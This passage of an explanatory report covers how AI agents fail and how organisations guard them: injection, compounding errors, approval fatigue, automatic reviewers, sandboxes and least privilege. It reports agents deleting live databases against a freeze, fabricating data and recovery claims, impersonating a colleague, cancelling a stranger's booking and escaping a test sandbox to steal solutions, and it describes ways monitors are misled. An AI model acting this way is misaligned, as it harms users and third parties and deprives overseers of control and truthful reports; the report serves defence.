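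As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no comparable US ruling. In one pending case described by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a company is seeking more than $100 million from Google over an allegedly invented statement that led customers to cancel contracts. A federal court sent the case back to a Minnesota state court in January 2026. In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

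None of these cases involved a prompt injection. If planted text made a chatbot defame someone, the company could argue that the attacker was responsible, and AB 316 still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. But prompt injection has headed OWASP's list since 2023, so the company would probably struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen an attack.

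## What changes when the model can act by itself?

The court cases concerned false answers that people read. An agent may act on a false answer or a planted instruction before anyone reads it. Long tasks increase the risk because later steps build on earlier mistakes. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve risky actions, but in a test with more than 1,000 people, most approved a clearly dangerous command.

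### From a wrong answer to a wrong action

If a model that can only write reads an email with planted instructions, it may produce a misleading summary, whereas an agent with access to the mailbox may forward or delete messages. A false statement can also do more harm when the model is an agent, because the agent may act on it, save it for later or pass it to another agent.

When a model can act by itself, a confusion that might have produced one odd sentence in a chatbot can stall a whole task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting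 for a reply.

Many agents also save notes for later sessions. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined the stored memory of two agents for suggestions that the user had never accepted. Between 86% and 100% of the suggestions in memory appeared as confirmed information. If an assistant suggested moving the backups to Sunday and the user never answered, a later session might start from a note that backups run on Sundays.

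An agent that writes itself a false note can get worse with practice. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), one agent that practised building towers wrote in its notes that placing blocks was unreliable and that it should throw them instead. Some agents with 30 hours of practice did worse than beginners, and the researchers suspect that notes like this one were the cause.

When one agent passes a false statement to another, there may be no indication that the statement was never checked. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes how a group of agents can settle on a falsehood as each one reuses it, but *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) notes that errors can also fade as they pass along a chain of agents.

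### Does a 1% error rate ruin a long task?

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that it gets 50 steps right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

or about 60%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation around to ask how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to $s$:

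$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the agent gets each step right. When $p$ is 99%, the agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps, so an improvement that looks tiny on a short test can matter a great deal on a long task.

The 60% figure is too gloomy if the agent repairs some of its mistakes. If it makes a mistake on a fraction $e$ of steps and repairs a fraction $r$ of those mistakes before they matter, the chance of finishing $n$ steps without a lasting mistake is

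$$(1 - e(1-r))^n$$

With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, this gives:

| Share of mistakes the agent repairs | Chance of no lasting mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 61% |
| Half | 78% |
| 90% | 95% |

Real agents vary widely in how often they recover from mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. After a first mistake, agents still completed the task in 30.5% of runs. Programming agents overlooked 76% of their mistakes but solved the task 72% of the time, because a failed test or an error message often exposed the problem. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they had less help from their environment in finding a fix.

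The errors also came in clusters. In programming, the error rate was 3.0% for steps that followed a correct step and 40.4% for steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next more likely. That is plausible, but hard tasks would also produce some of this clustering, because every step in them is more likely to be wrong.

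Researchers who study the length of tasks that agents can complete have run into the same difficulty. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure might stay roughly constant throughout a task, in which case doubling the task's length would square the chance of success. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that results from many tasks cannot distinguish a falling risk within each task from differences in difficulty between tasks.

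Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting errors into a model's history and then giving it the next step of a simple addition task. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the model made. Models that write out their reasoning before answering were largely unaffected. The experiment is better evidence that errors can cause further errors, though adding numbers is much simpler than running a company's servers.

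Independent errors are therefore a useful starting assumption, but real results can be better or worse than it predicts. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks. By the same calculation, it should have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The ten models in the study averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on the longer ones, above the roughly 34% that the calculation would give.

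An agent can also fail when it has the evidence it needs to correct a mistake. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, an observation or message contradicted the mistake while there was still time to correct it, but the agents did not use this evidence in 88% of those cases. A Claude model labelled the runs, and the sample contained only failures, so these figures don't show how often agents catch mistakes in general. They do suggest having a separate program or model read the evidence. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs, because in most of the others the plan itself was wrong and the agent would have repeated it.

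### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted the live database. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin said the agent also fabricated reports and user data. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told him restoring the data would not work, but that he recovered it manually. If he had believed the agent, the data might have stayed lost.

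The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". The same model generated that explanation, so it is weak evidence of what went wrong. Replit responded with changes that did not depend on it: the company separated test databases from live ones, improved its recovery system and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

A similar deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and its backups with a single command. The outage lasted 30 hours.

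The database was on Railway, a cloud platform. Abdelwahab gives Railway's explanation in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's computer and treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. The token gave access to everything in the account, and Railway's software carried out the command at once. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reports that when the founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent for an explanation, it said it had "guessed instead of verifying".

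Railway later recovered the data and changed the interface the agent had used so that deletions can be undone for 48 hours, as its website already allowed. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. That seems fair, because a token limited to the test system would have protected the live data whatever the agent assumed.

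Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged or leaked files, or had flaws that could cause them to do so. The model chose a wrong action in 130 of them and followed a planted instruction in 21. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in another 11%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases involved some permanent loss.

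Public reports overrepresent dramatic failures, and victims may never notice an injection, so the ratio of 130 to 21 doesn't measure relative risk. It is still a reason not to spend the whole security budget on injection.

A successful result can also hide damage. In one run that Rahman and colleagues studied, an agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the test still recorded the task as solved.

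### A gym booking with no injection and no hallucination

Some harmful actions involve neither planted text nor a false statement. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, an Australian man's AI assistant found a flaw in a gym's booking system and used it to book classes months beyond the normal limit. The man was also fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the assistant could move him to the top.

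The assistant cancelled one person's reservation to test whether it could cancel other people's. Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes its message that the test "actually went through" and that the man was now third. According to Willison (2026), the assistant was OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the case to specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user intended. The agent in this case could not reverse the cancellation.

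There was no injection for a filter to find, and the agent's message was accurate, so a fact-checker would have passed it. The gym could have prevented the harm by checking who owned a reservation before cancelling it. The user's software could also have required approval for any change to another person's booking, but only if it could detect that the booking belonged to someone else.

A more serious case became public a month earlier. OpenAI had tested the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal deployment safeguards deliberately left off. In a note of 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes how the models exploited an unknown flaw in other software to reach the internet, then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the test's solutions. The reported cause was again that the models pursued an assigned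 goal by means nobody had approved.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: it goes further than the user wanted, makes an honest mistake, follows an injection, or pursues a goal of its own. Defences against injection and hallucination address only some of these, but a control that blocks dangerous actions can help with all four.

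### What six cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* as joint guidance. It sorts the risks of agentic AI into five groups.

| Risk group | Example based on the guidance |
|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a purchasing agent's broad access to change contracts |
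| Design and configuration | Software checks an agent's permissions at start-up and never checks them again |
| Behaviour | An agent that must keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | One agent hallucinates a result and other agents accept it as true |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment, and nobody can tell which one caused an error |

The guidance treats injection and hallucination as ways a badly designed system can fail, rather than giving either its own group. That treatment fits the PocketOS and gym cases well.

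The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to expand their access gradually. They want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also say that a person should approve any high-impact action in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions qualify.

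Organisations already seem to go beyond this advice. The guidance says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. It also says they support "mission-critical capabilities", though some may do only minor jobs, such as sorting documents. It gives no figures for how many organisations use agents or what they use them for.

The best available figures come from coding tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with the coding agent start with permission checks switched off. Claude Code's users don't represent users at all organisations, but many have access to valuable code and live systems.

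### The case for more autonomy

The strongest security argument for autonomy is speed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (July 2026) warned that attackers may use AI to develop working exploits within hours and to target many victims at once. A security operations centre that must wake someone before disconnecting a laptop gives such attackers more time.

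In its note of 24 July, the Directorate calls agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. It recommends giving them more autonomy only as confidence and assurance improve, with approval points for risky actions and a way to reverse what the agents do.

Autonomy also lets people do other work while the agent runs. Anthropic found that business users of auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an automatic check, submitted about 25% more code changes. However, early adopters may already have been more productive.

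The case for letting an agent act alone to save time is strongest for actions that a team can undo, such as locking an account. Saving a few minutes would rarely justify letting an agent wipe a server. An attacker might also exploit fast responses by triggering false alarms so that an agent disconnects healthy systems.

### Do people read what they approve?

People often approved requests without reading them long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recounts that few users pay attention to permission screens when they install an app, and many accept familiar-looking consent boxes automatically. With agents, a request may also lack the information needed to judge it. The PocketOS command, for example, identified the storage volume by a string of letters and numbers, so someone reading it might not have known that the volume held live data.

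Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. This rate is limited evidence of how carefully users review requests, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

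Anthropic's experiment gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring.

Human reviewers rejected only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Human reviewers caught only 6 that the automatic check missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

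The testers weren't protecting their own code, so developers guarding their own company's database might do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since the automatic check is its product. But the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from people getting used to clicking "approve".

When Claude presents a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they suggest that people look at the plans. An organisation could require approval for the plan, then again only before the agent does something irreversible.

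### What developers use instead

Developers have tried to reduce approval requests by using a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections an agent can reach and lets it work freely within those limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that automatically approving sandboxed actions reduced Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. This helps only if someone has configured the sandbox correctly.

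OpenAI uses a second agent to review actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would have interrupted the user under the old system. The reviewer approved 713 and rejected 7, and in 4 of those 7 cases Codex found a safer way to continue. This left the user with 3 requests instead of 720.

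In artificial tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It rejected 99.3% of actions caused by the main types of injection, but only 90.2% when the test included deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead the reviewer. It also has no access to what the agent does inside the sandbox.

In Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, an action classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Neither a persuasive explanation nor text planted on a web page can therefore influence it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

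In an earlier test on real activity, this classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

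These systems look better than approval by a tired person, but not necessarily better than careful review. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making users choose between constant requests and an automatic reviewer they barely control. A sensible compromise is to let software review routine actions and have people review a few serious ones, with a plain description of what each would change.

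### Which earlier responses carry over?

Least privilege is the existing safeguard that applies best to agents. It limits the damage from planted text, mistakes and overeager behaviour, as long as the agent can't find a more powerful credential, as one did at PocketOS. The gym case is harder because the booking system gave every customer more power than its owner intended.

Checking a model's claims against an independent record also helps when the model can act, but the check has to come before the action, because someone who checks the agent's final report may find the error too late. For example, software could look up whether a storage volume holds live data before it passes on a command to delete the volume.

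Logs matter more when a model can act by itself, because an agent may report success after a failure. The joint guidance recommends isolating agents so that they cannot write to the logs. Investigators can then check an agent's report against logs it could not have altered.

Organisations also need ways to undo what an agent has done. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the changes looked useful to the agent, but the user could still reject them. Holding changes this way would have helped with many of the file deletions in the public reports, but it cannot take back a leaked password or a sent email, so organisations have to block those actions before they happen.
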